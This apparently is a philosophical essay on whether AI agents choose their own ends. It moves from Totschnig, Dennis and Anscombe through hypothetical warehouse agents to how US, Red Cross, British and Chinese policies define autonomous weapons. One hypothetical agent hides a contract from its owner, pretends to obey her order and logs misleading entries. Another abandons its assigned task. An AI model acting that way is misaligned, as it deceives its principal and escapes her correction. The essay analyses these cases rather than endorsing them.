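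In Totschnig's view, a goal's *validity*, or whether it is worth pursuing, also depends on the agent's understanding. A general intelligence would understand that a goal gets its force from some value it is supposed to further, and that without such a value it has no force. So it would adopt only goals that seem valid in light of the values it recognizes. Totschnig considers four main positions on where values come from, which are the objective world, reason, evolution and the subjective will. On each, he expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values there.

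Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but it depends on the claim that understanding reasons moves the agent that understands them, and defenders of finality can reject that claim. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is true of humans. An agent may know that people think goals need a ground without needing one for its own goal. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and a paper clip machine could write an accurate textbook on the nature of values without being moved by them. Totschnig's argument does weaken premise 1 of the finality argument, because it shows how much the premise assumes about how a mind must work.

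Dennis (2020), a computer scientist, attacked the finality argument in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig. An agent can only choose the action that its model of the world predicts will be best, and no model is perfect. So an agent that would never knowingly change its goal might still change it by accident. Real systems also don't always pick the action with the highest predicted score. They may settle for a good-enough action when time is short, or prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected payoff. Some AI planning systems don't maximize anything, and would stop once they had made enough paper clips. Dennis therefore thinks it likely that people will build machines that can and will change their goals. The point about accidental change, though, shows only that goals can change, not that agents can choose to change them.

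Dennis also disputes that a fixed final goal rules out full autonomy. She imagines a machine whose final goal is always the good of humanity, but which takes up and drops lesser goals, including making paper clips, as circumstances change. She notes that many people would call it fully autonomous. How convincing this is depends on how much the final goal leaves the machine to decide. A machine told to make as many paper clips as possible has to decide only how to do it, while one told to serve humanity has to decide most of what people argue about in politics and ethics.

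Each side accuses the other of picturing AI wrongly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against attributing human quirks to machines, and Totschnig says the two of them model future AI on today's narrow programs. In a research-ethics blog post about Totschnig's article, Segerdahl (2022) asks whether it makes sense to look for the right human self-image to project onto AI. Observing AI systems may help more than either picture. Today's language-model agents have a far broader view of the world than Totschnig's example of a narrow system, a self-driving car that can learn only about road traffic. Whether training gives these agents stable final goals is an empirical question, discussed again in the section on losing control of AI.

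### Human ends also come from outside

If an end from outside could never become an agent's own, no human would be self-directed, because human ends come from outside too. Evolution gave us hunger and affection for our children, and most people's religion, language and idea of a good job come from the place where they grew up. Castelfranchi's list of where goals come from puts evolution and design under the same heading, "inborn/given".

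Someone might object that evolution had no plan, whereas a designer does. The philosopher Alfred Mele tests this idea with a story about a goddess who assembles a zygote so that the adult it becomes, Ernie, will do a particular deed thirty years later. Another man has the same constitution by chance, and he deliberates, feels regret and changes his mind in the same way Ernie does. Some philosophers conclude that neither man is free, and others that both are. Most find it hard to explain why the goddess's plan alone should make the difference.

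The definition of self-direction used here includes *being able to revise* one's ends. An agent that revises an end has to judge it by something, such as another end or a value, which also came from somewhere. So nobody can have chosen all of their ends from nothing. A self-directed person can question any particular end in light of the others and act on the answer. A machine could do this with ends that engineers gave it, provided the engineers hadn't put any of those ends beyond question.

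### Who can still withdraw the task

Ferreira's test avoids the problem of origins by calling an agent *delegated* if someone holds a revocable mandate over it and *autonomous* if nobody does. One of Ferreira's examples of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself, even though people chose the game.

Ferreira also separates authority from ownership. An owner keeps an agent running and can shut it down, but this power is not a mandate, so an autonomous agent can have an owner. For example, a customer might hold the mandate on an agent that a vendor operates. The customer can end the agent's authority to act for them, and the vendor can switch the agent off.

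This property differs from self-direction, and each can occur without the other. Version C has dropped the company's task for its bird catalog, but the company never gave up its mandate, so for Ferreira C is a delegated agent exceeding its authority. C chooses its own ends but is not autonomous in Ferreira's sense. The game-playing program is autonomous in that sense, although it has never chosen an end.

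### A survey ship whose makers are gone

Suppose a company builds an unmanned ship to map the seabed. The ship plans its own routes, repairs its own sensors and runs on sunlight. The company then dissolves, with no successor, and nobody alive has the codes to change the ship's task. The ship keeps mapping. It has complete operational independence, since nobody can approve its steps. The accounts disagree about whether it is autonomous in any further sense.

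| Account | What it asks about the ship | Is the ship autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Does it care which of its desires moves it? | Not unless it has desires about its own desires |
| Christman | Would it resist its goal on learning how the company installed it? | Not if it is unable to reflect on the question |
| Luck and d'Inverno | Does it have motivations that generate its goals? | Yes, if the engineers built in mapping as a motivation |
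| Castelfranchi | Does it have goals of its own? | Only in the executive sense |
| Totschnig | Could it reconsider the mapping? | Not while the goal stays fixed |
| Ferreira | Does anyone hold a mandate over it? | Yes, if it counts as an agent at all |

The last row includes a condition because Ferreira classifies a system as an agent only if it has standing intent, perception of its situation, appraisal of what matters, selection of behavior within constraints, and feedback. A ship without them would be merely an "unmandated system". Luck and d'Inverno's answer depends on how the engineers wrote the software, since the software could treat "map the seabed" as either a goal or a motivation and produce the same charts.

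Two changes to the story show what each account depends on. If a court appoints an administrator, who recovers the codes and takes on the power to redirect the ship, nothing on board changes, but for Ferreira the ship is now delegated rather than autonomous. On the other accounts its status stays the same, because its relation to its goal hasn't changed. If instead nobody recovers the codes, but the ship concludes that mapping for no one is pointless and starts recording whale song for its own sake, then for Totschnig it is now fully autonomous. For Ferreira its status hasn't changed, because there is still nobody who holds a mandate.

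A harbor master who sees the original ship approaching might ask what it will do next and who can call it off. He can answer the first question from its old plan, since the ship still pursues the end its company gave it. The second question falls under Ferreira's account, which requires every agent, including an autonomous one, to have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down. The ship has had no such owner since its company dissolved. If the harbor master heard that the ship was "autonomous" in Ferreira's sense and concluded that it might come to want the harbor for itself, he would make the same mistake as someone who infers an agenda from version B's unsupervised orders.

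## Where choosing means becomes choosing ends

Version B of the warehouse agent chooses suppliers and delivery dates in order to keep the shelves full, an end the company chose. But the company wants full shelves only so that it can sell things, so for the owner they are a means. At the level of individual orders, having potting soil in stock by April is an end, which B chose and which Tuesday's order serves. Whether B chooses means or ends seems to depend on the level at which someone describes its work. If that were the whole story, any machine would count as self-directed when described at a low enough level, and the difference between operational independence and self-direction would be a matter of wording.

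### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe worked out how such levels fit together. She imagined a man pumping water into the cistern of a house from a source that someone else has poisoned. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner expects better rulers to replace them and has told the man all of this.

A man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. As Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Anscombe held that the man performs one action, which fits a series of descriptions. Each description after the first gives the intention behind the action as the previous one describes it.

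No description in the series is privileged, which seems to help the objection, but the series runs in only one direction. The man poisons the household by pumping, not the other way round. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998), notes that Anscombe's "Why?" questions run through the descriptions in the reverse of the order of reasoning from end to means. "Means" and "end" are therefore relative in the way that "north of" is. Paris is north of Madrid and south of London, and neither fact is a matter of wording.

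Some true descriptions of an action don't belong in the series. In the passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, the pump clicks out a rhythm and the man's arm casts a face-like shadow on a rockery. If he hasn't noticed the rhythm, he can't give a reason for tapping it. Similarly, B's orders may keep a trucking firm in business without B aiming at that.

The series also stops somewhere. Anscombe thought that once a person has said what makes the thing they want desirable, it no longer makes sense to ask "What for?" She rejected the Aristotelian argument that there must be one final end for everything a person does, so different series can stop at different places. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, points out that the pumper's action stops before his highest hope, which is that the new rulers will bring about a utopia. He has no working idea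 of how that would happen, so bringing it about is not something he is doing. B may be in a similar position. The owner hopes the firm will flourish for decades, but B's reasons can stop at the shelves.

Anscombe also gave a condition for one goal to serve another. Someone does one thing to bring about another only if they would treat "but if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with that intention. In her example, a man can't be going upstairs to get a camera that he knows is in the basement. This condition lets other people check how someone's goals are linked.

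### Goals too vague to act on

The pumper's goals are definite, but many instructions are not. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and Matra Transport spent around half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and arrive without stops or changes. Many commuters would want that, but the description didn't specify what to build, so no supplier could have bid on a part. The designers had to decide what the goal was as well as how to reach it.

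David Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, found room for this kind of thinking in Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about what is "toward the end". Wiggins argued that the phrase can mean either a cause that produces a settled end, as a drug relieves pain, or a constituent, something that itself counts as achieving the end in whole or in part. For a family that wants a good vacation, the train tickets are a cause, and swimming every morning is a constituent. Choosing the train over the car leaves their end unchanged, but choosing the beach over the museums settles part of what a good vacation is for them.

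Henry Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treated this as a relation between two ends that differs from both deducing an action from a rule and finding means to an end. In one of his examples, a student named Charlene wants to become surgeon general, but learns that she would have to cheat in organic chemistry to have any chance of entering medical school. She balks, decides that she doesn't want the respect of people who have no qualms about cheating, and settles on law.

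Whether Charlene has changed her end depends on which end is meant. Jagannathan, in a University of Chicago dissertation on Aristotle, suggests that her more ultimate end is something like a fulfilling career. If so, she has kept that end and changed what would count as achieving it. But she has given up the more specific end of becoming surgeon general and adopted another.

Jagannathan nevertheless objects to reading Aristotle this way, because Aristotle's deliberation finishes with a decision to do something, whereas Charlene's thinking produces a new general aim. Agnes Callard likewise holds that for Aristotle the end stays fixed while a person deliberates. These are good reasons to doubt that specification was Aristotle's idea, but they don't remove the problem that Aramis illustrates, because somebody still had to decide what to build.

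For definite goals, Jagannathan's own example supports the ordinary distinction between means and ends. If my end is to be in Prague, it guides my choice of route only by requiring that I get there. If trying to buy a ticket to Warsaw reliably produced a ticket to Prague, I would try to buy one to Warsaw. B's choice between two suppliers of the same soil is like this, and it doesn't change the company's end.

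When a goal is vague, something has to guide the choice of what counts as achieving it. According to *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson's earlier dissertation, a person's other ends bear on that choice, and the difficulty is to avoid choosing arbitrarily. Charlene relied on her own honesty. An agent working for someone else might rely on what its principal cares about or on preferences from its training, and these could lead to very different results.

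### A ladder of goals for the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse belongs to a firm that sells garden supplies. The table lists five of its goals, from highest to lowest, and shows who sets each one for three different systems.

| Goal | A script with a fixed order list | Version B, with the instruction "keep the shelves full" | An agent with only the instruction "make the firm succeed" |
|---|---|---|---|
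| **5. Make the firm succeed** | Company | Company | Company chooses the words, agent decides what counts as success |
| **4. Sell garden supplies to local households** | Company | Company | Agent |
| **3. Keep the warehouse stocked** | Company | Company | Agent |
| **2. Have potting soil in by April** | Company | Version B | Agent |
| **1. Order ten pallets on Tuesday** | Company | Version B | Agent |

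An agent that receives only a high rung has to settle every rung below it, unless it asks, because specific decisions, such as whether to order soil on Tuesday, still have to be made. The agent in the last column might work out that the warehouse loses money and lease it to a furniture company. It would then stop ordering stock, as version C did when it took up its bird catalog, so the two agents' order books would look the same. But the leasing agent could explain its decision with a series of reasons that leads up to the company's instruction, while version C's reasons would lead only to the bird catalog.

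The top rung, "make the firm succeed", leaves the agent more to decide than the wording suggests. Success could mean a large profit this year, survival for another fifty years, or steady work for forty employees. These are constituents of success in Wiggins's sense, so an agent that ranks them is deciding part of the owner's end, perhaps a part she had never decided herself, even if it is trying in good faith to carry out her instruction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes agents with "full autonomy", which can pursue any number of subgoals without explicit checks, and observes that in the limit people would have to trust them with moral decisions. An agent told to make the firm succeed faces such decisions because it has to decide, among other things, whose jobs matter. But it is still filling in rungs below an instruction that it need not have chosen.

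Current systems already divide the levels of means and ends among several agents. *ScopeAct* (2026) presents a system that operates a phone. A "Reasoning Agent" turns the user's instruction into an ordered list of subgoals, and a "Selection Agent" chooses the individual actions for each one. If the Selection Agent takes twelve actions without finishing a subgoal, control returns to the Reasoning Agent, which can revise that subgoal or replan the ones that follow. The Reasoning Agent chooses a subgoal such as opening the calendar as a means to the goal the user set, and the Selection Agent receives that subgoal as an end.

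A principal can also fix particular lower-level choices in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks an employee's travel after a meeting moves. The employee must arrive before the meeting starts and keep the same cabin class unless someone approves a change. The agent may act alone only on domestic trips where the fare rises by no more than 200. If it doesn't know when the meeting starts, it has to ask. The agent still picks the airline and the flight, but it doesn't have to guess how much the company would pay for convenience.

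### Orders that leave room

Armies have long had to decide how much to let subordinates decide for themselves. The U.S. Army's 2012 doctrine defines mission command as the use of orders that enable "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The commander supplies a purpose, and subordinates work out much of how to achieve it.

The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command* explains why subordinate leaders need the freedom to act on events that the original plan didn't address. No single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle. The enemy may behave unexpectedly, a route may become impassable, or a unit may use up its supplies too fast, and subordinate leaders often understand such events better than their commanders do.

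A captain might be ordered to take a bridge so that a supply column can cross the river by nightfall. If she finds the bridge destroyed and secures a ford two miles upstream instead, she has abandoned her objective and chosen another at the level of "take the bridge", but she has done what her commander wanted at the level of "get the column across". If she instead attacked a nearby town to advance her career, mission command would not cover her decision, even if the attack succeeded.

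The captain is a self-directed person who could resign her commission. But mission command gives her wide latitude over intermediate objectives without requiring her to choose the purpose of the operation. A being that couldn't revise its final goals could in principle use the same latitude.

This practice is harder to apply to software agents. The Army lists "shared understanding" among the seven principles of mission command, along with competence and trust. A captain who has trained with her commander can guess what he would want at the ford. An agent that has read one sentence of instructions may have much less to go on.

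The arrangement often causes friction even among soldiers. General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* reports that senior leaders still expected to keep a good deal of control while their subordinates were eager for more autonomy. This disagreement is about how closely commanders should direct their subordinates, and a lieutenant who wants more autonomy in this sense isn't asking to decide what the war is for.

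### Filling in a goal and replacing it

"B chose its own end" is therefore incomplete, much like "Paris is north". In full, B chose to have potting soil in stock by April to serve the company's fixed goal of full shelves. An agent can decide more or less of an end, and it decides more as its instructions become higher-level and vaguer.

A line that is hard to place exactly can still separate clear cases. Anscombe made this point in a pamphlet opposing an honorary degree for President Truman. Some people argued that drawing a line was useless because nobody could say exactly who counts as innocent in war. She replied that wherever the line falls, some things lie well to one side of it.

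Version C is clearly choosing its own end, by Anscombe's condition for one goal to serve another. If version B learns that nobody will buy potting soil this spring, it cancels the order. If the leasing agent learns that the lease will bankrupt the firm, it drops the lease. But version C already knows that the bird catalog does nothing for the shelves, and it carries on because it was never making the catalog for their sake. An agent *fills in* a goal if news about that goal, or a correction about what the principal meant by it, can still change the agent's choices, and *replaces* the goal if neither can.

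Garver, reviewing Richardson's book, describes a similar contrast in human deliberation. A person may start out wanting national security and come to choose courageous deeds, which narrows the aim to something they can achieve themselves. Another may start out wanting to be a doctor, learn more about medicine, and choose law school instead. Garver rightly counts both as deliberating about ends. But if a principal had assigned the original aims, only the first person could still claim to be working on the assignment.

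Carrying on regardless can also be a malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* mentions a cook who keeps chopping nuts after finishing the salad. If a software fault made B reorder soil forever, B would continue whatever it learned about the shelves, but it would not have adopted buying soil as a goal of its own. The check shows whether a piece of work still serves the principal's goal, but further evidence is needed to show that the agent has a different goal of its own.

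### An owner who would have refused

Suppose the owner of the garden-supply firm inherited it from her grandmother, who founded it to serve the town's small-scale gardeners. She tells an agent to make the firm succeed, and leaves for a month. The agent calculates that small customers cost more to serve than they bring in, so it closes their accounts and signs a contract with a chain of golf courses. Profits double, but the owner is appalled when she returns. She would have refused the plan if she had seen it.

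Ferreira traces the trouble to the point where an agent turns a mandate into intentions. Those intentions may differ from what the principal meant, and any difference affects everything the agent does afterward. The principal can't see the agent's internal state and has only the accounts and activity logs to judge by.

If the agent reopens the accounts after she explains what she meant, its mistake was misreading a vague goal. It decided part of her end for her, badly, and may have lost her customers she can't win back. But it still deferred to her interpretation. She can prevent a repeat by specifying more of the intermediate goals herself, or by requiring the agent to ask before it drops any group of customers.

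Suppose the agent foresaw the owner's objection and kept the golf contract out of its weekly reports until the chain had signed. When she orders it to reopen the accounts, it agrees, then keeps closing them under another heading. Its logs describe this as work toward the firm's success. Anscombe considered a pumper who knows about the poison but claims, "I was only doing my job of pumping", and she asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them. On Millgram's reading, she thought this absurd, since anyone accused of murder could then escape by announcing a more innocent aim. Like the pumper's claim, the log entries don't settle what the agent intends. It is now pursuing its own idea of success, which the owner can no longer correct.

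An agent's refusal to obey doesn't always prove that it has chosen its own ends. Odysseus's sailors were following his earlier orders when they ignored his pleas to be untied. If the owner had told the agent not to let her keep unprofitable accounts out of sentiment, it could have refused to reopen them and still been pursuing her goal.

She gave no such instruction, so the agent has replaced her goal. Whether it is also self-directed depends on how it came to its idea of success. Training may have made it equate success with profit in a way no argument could change. It would then resemble Bostrom's paper clip machine, which resists its makers without having chosen its end. But if it considered the owner's idea of success, compared it with profit and could have chosen either, it chose what the firm was for. In both cases she needs a way to shut it off, but only in the second could she hope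 to change its mind by arguing about what her firm is for.

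## Target selection in autonomous-weapons policy

Governments must decide how many of the smaller decisions to leave to a weapon, much as an army does when it gives a captain an objective. In their policies, a weapon that "selects" its own targets does something much narrower than deciding whom to fight. The policies differ on how much a weapon must do by itself to count as autonomous.

### What the US directive means by "select"

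US policy rests on Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under both editions, a weapon system is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The 2023 edition counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous, even though a person can step in and stop them, because they can attack without that person's input.

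A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive lets it do nearly everything else by itself, including finding and tracking potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the ones the operator has selected, timing the shot and steering itself to impact. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. The drones could correct their flight paths after losing radio contact, identify and prioritize targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. They still fit the semi-autonomous category because operators had picked the target groups on their screens.

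Homing missiles fall into this category too, even "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to something only after launch. The directive includes them only if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are those the operator picked. The classification therefore depends partly on how people fire the missile. If a crew launched the same missile toward a busy road with no particular vehicle in mind, the seeker would select the target.

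The 2023 edition also defines a specific target group as a discrete set, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. The definition excludes general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of tank. An operator who points to six tanks by a river has therefore selected a target group. If the operator enters only the model of tank, no target has been selected, and a weapon that then finds and attacks such a tank is autonomous. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had no glossary entry for the term, which left room to argue that every tank of one model formed a group.

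The definition of "target selection" changed from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, in 2012, to the "identification" of a target for engagement, in 2023. "Determination" suggests a judgment, while "identification" is closer to what a seeker does when it compares a signal with a stored pattern. The new wording probably reclassified few weapons, since a weapon that identifies something for engagement and then attacks it has also, in the older sense, determined that it should be hit. But it made the glossary harder to follow, because identifying *potential* targets is one of the jobs a semi-autonomous weapon may do. If software outlines nine vehicles on a screen and the operator taps two, the software has identified nine potential targets and the operator has selected two.

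Elsewhere the directive assumes that people choose the ends. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, so whether a weapon selected the right target depends on what they intended. The glossary's open-ended list of causes of failure includes human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield, but it does not mention a weapon developing different goals.

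### Six rungs from the war aim to the shot

A military operation has a ladder of goals, like the garden-supply firm's. Suppose an air force wants to get its bombers through a defended valley. It could fire a homing missile at a radar that an operator has chosen, or send a loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds a target.

| Rung | Example | Homing missile | Loitering weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
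| **War aim** | Retake an occupied province | Government | Government |
| **Mission** | Clear a path for the bombers | Commander | Commander |
| **Area and time** | One valley, from 2 to 4 a.m. | Commander | Commander |
| **Target class** | Enemy air-defense radars | Commander | Commander, through the weapon's settings |
| **Individual target** | The radar on the northern ridge | Operator | Weapon |
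| **Moment of firing** | 3:12 a.m. | Operator | Weapon |

The US directive draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons somewhere between choosing a class of target and choosing an individual target, with the specific target group in between. It allows a semi-autonomous weapon to make the lowest-level decision, when to fire. A weapon that also chooses which radar to hit is autonomous. Like version B picking a supplier, it is choosing a means, since it strikes that radar because a commander wanted radars destroyed.

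A weapon can meet the definition however much its commanders and operators specify in advance. One weapon may hunt a single type of radar in a single valley for two hours, and another may hunt any military vehicle across a whole country for a month. Both are autonomous weapon systems, although the people who sent the second specified far less. A separate rule in the directive addresses this difference by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get more input from an operator.

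A weapon might make several higher-level decisions and still not be self-directed. If it were ordered only to clear a path for the bombers, and it decided for itself to attack radars, and where, it would be working out how to achieve its commander's goal, as a good captain would. It would be choosing its own ends if it concluded that the war was not worth fighting and flew home.

A Just Security article describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to take cover. The glossary doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one at a time. The article suggests that this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of target, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be accountable for an unlawful strike that followed.

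If the drones kept these particular tanks in view as the tanks drove off, they are still attacking the group that a person selected. If they can recognize only that model of tank, they will attack any such tank in the area, including one that was never part of the formation. The target has then changed from the operator's group to a type of tank, which the 2023 edition excludes. By its definitions, the swarm would have begun to operate as an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, without anyone changing its software or orders.

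### A drone that could attack alone but waits

The two main definitions describe an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended by its designers or users to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on intent, some weapons appear to fit both.

Just Security's example is the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. An Altius can recognize and track targets by itself and coordinate attacks with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call on every target. The drone may therefore be able to work as an autonomous weapon while its owners run it as a semi-autonomous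 one. Bradshaw and colleagues described the same gap between what a machine is able to do and what people let it do.

A weapon's classification affects how much review it needs. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most of them before formal development, and a similar panel to approve them again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt unless they also have a mode meant to work autonomously. Some autonomous weapons are exempt too, such as supervised systems that protect bases or ships against sudden attack, if they target equipment and not people. Outsiders have trouble checking how the process works. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was unwilling to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

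The directive also requires the designers of both kinds of weapon to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither edition makes clear what level is appropriate, or who decides. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. That is a fair point about war, but it means the phrase rules out little. A commander who chose only the valley, the hours and the class of radar has exercised some judgment, and the directive provides no way to show that it was too little.

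### The Red Cross and the target profile

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, uses a definition close to the American one. It counts a weapon as autonomous if the weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and it calls these two tasks the weapon's *critical functions*. A gun bolted to the ground is therefore an autonomous weapon if it selects and fires at targets without human intervention. Other abilities don't affect the classification, so a drone doesn't qualify just because it takes off, navigates and lands by itself if a person picks the target.

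In its 2021 position, the committee said that once a person switches on such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalized *target profile*. A profile is a description that a sensor can check, such as the signals of a certain radar or the heat and outline of an armored vehicle. The person who activated the weapon doesn't choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike, and may never know them.

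On this account, "select" can mean very little. The committee considers even landmines a rudimentary kind of autonomous weapon. An anti-personnel mine has a profile with one entry, pressure above a certain weight, and it "selects" whoever steps on it without forming any view about that person. The US directive excludes mines from its scope, so this comparison does not arise under it.

The two definitions can also give different answers when the target is a group. Suppose an operator picks a formation of ten tanks, and the weapon chooses which ones to hit. Under the Pentagon's definition, the operator selected the target, because a particular formation is a specific target group. On a strict reading of the Red Cross position, the weapon is autonomous, because no person chose the individual tanks. A treaty that followed the American wording would therefore allow attacks on formations that the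 Red Cross might want to restrict.

### Definitions that require more

Britain's Ministry of Defence used a far more demanding definition in doctrine published in 2011 and repeated in 2017. An autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and use that understanding, along with its perception of its surroundings, to choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The doctrine classed anything that followed programmed rules to a predictable outcome as automated rather than autonomous.

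In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticized this definition for differing from those of most other governments. The committee thought the difference would make it harder for Britain to take part in the international debate, and asked the government to align its definition with the others. The government declined at the time. In December 2023 another Lords committee, which had studied AI in weapon systems, urged the government to adopt a working definition, because by then it had none.

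The British definition sets a high bar because it requires a system to in some sense understand its commander's intent, as well as find its own way to fulfill it. But a weapon could do both while still pursuing its commander's goal rather than setting its own.

China put forward a list in a paper for the Geneva weapons talks in 2018. It proposed that lethal autonomous weapons have at least five features:

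- They carry enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control during the whole execution of the task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It evolves, which means that it learns through interaction with its environment and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

The last feature comes closest of any in these definitions to a machine choosing its own ends, but it still falls short. A drone that unexpectedly taught itself to recognize camouflaged trucks would have a new function but would still serve the same end. To choose its own ends, it would need to revise the purpose of its attacks.

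The list is also odd because an army would have little use for a weapon that it could not stop and that struck regardless of the target, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China said in the same month that it favored a ban on using such weapons, though not on developing them. If a weapon must have all five features to count, a ban would cover almost nothing that a competent military wants to buy.

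### Four weapons under four definitions

Four weapons show how the choice of definition affects which weapons count as autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys radar emitters. The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may have hunted down retreating fighters and supply convoys in Libya's civil war without a data link to an operator, according to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council. Its manufacturer, STM, says that an operator carries out its precision strikes and disputes that it is fully autonomous. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets where jamming cuts off radio control. The guided missile in the table homes in on a tank that an operator has picked.

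| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross | Former British definition | China's 2018 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harpy** | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated | Not covered |
| **Kargu-2** | Autonomous if it picked its own targets in Libya; semi-autonomous if an operator did | Same condition | Automated | Not covered |
| **V2U** | Autonomous, if the reports are right | Autonomous, if the reports are right | Probably automated | Not covered on what is publicly known |
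| **Guided missile** | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Automated | Not covered |

Just Security says the Harpy was only "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but the class-or-type rule makes the case for calling it autonomous fairly strong, because a person chooses the class of target, radar emitters, and the drone finds the individual radar. The drone doesn't need a model of what its commander hopes to achieve to do that, so it fails the British requirement. It also fails China's, if only because it doesn't evolve.

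The Kargu-2 entry depends on what the operators did on a particular day in Libya, which the two sides dispute, so examining the drone can't settle it. The 2012 directive had a rule for this kind of situation, although it bound only US forces. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it was not to attack targets that an operator had not already selected.

A government could truthfully say it owned no autonomous weapons while operating Harpies, if it used the British or the Chinese definition. British ministers said in those years that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Under the ministry's own definition, this meant that Britain would not build weapons able to understand higher-level intent. Listeners who had the American or Red Cross definition in mind would have taken it as a promise not to build weapons that pick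 their own targets, which the ministers had not made.

The old British definition is also easier to meet than it seemed in 2018. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the drones it expects armies to need. A commander would give such a drone a goal, and the drone would plan its route, find the target and choose how to strike it. It might well satisfy the old British definition. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" of this kind, with Russia closest, but later writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The two statements are consistent only if the second uses "fully autonomous" in the looser sense of the US directive, and CSIS doesn't point out the change.

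### Machines that "decide"

Officials, campaigners and journalists usually write that machines "decide" rather than that they "identify an individual target for engagement". The substitution test shows whether this wording does any harm in a given case.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, has warned that fully autonomous weapons would decide who lives and dies without further human intervention, and that this would cross a moral threshold. In the operational sense of "autonomous", this means that the weapons would identify and kill people without a person approving each death. The campaign can argue that this crosses a moral threshold without claiming that the weapons have purposes of their own. If anything, its complaint is that the machine has no view about the person it kills.

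The Ukrainian news story *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (UNN, September 2026) reported that the United States and Russia had weakened the rules for combat AI, and that machines may get more freedom to decide whom to attack. A UN draft no longer required a person to check each target before a strike. UNN warned that this could lead to more mistaken attacks and more civilian casualties. A reader who took the story to mean that machines would choose sides in the war would have misunderstood it, but the warning would still apply, because it depends only on the removal of the human check.

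Reassurances that a human is "in the loop" also depend on what the human selects. As Just Security explains, the phrase roughly corresponds to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, in which an operator selects the targets, while a human "on the loop" comes closest to its operator-supervised category. In that sense, Directive 3000.09 does not keep a human in the loop for every weapon, because it sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without an operator selecting the target. It would do so only if "in the loop" meant that a person had chosen something broader, such as the area or class of target, and a minefield also meets that standard.

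Defenders of the American approach have a good reply to anyone who thinks the term "autonomous weapon" attributes a will to the machine. The definition is functional, as CSIS puts it, and depends on the human's role in targeting, not on what the weapon consists of. A machine in a packing plant can select ripe tomatoes and reject green ones without anyone supposing that it wants something. On this reply, "autonomous weapon" likewise implies nothing about ends, and critics who treat it as a claim about machine agency are attacking a position that the Pentagon never took.

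The reply is correct about the directive, and it has a practical advantage. Testers can run a weapon on a range to find out whether it attacks without an operator's input, but they would have no comparable test for whether it endorsed its own goals. However, a definition that leaves out a weapon's ends doesn't show that the weapon has none of its own. Engineers can be confident that the Harpy has none because they know how its seeker works. For a weapon controlled by a general-purpose AI model, they would need evidence about the model.

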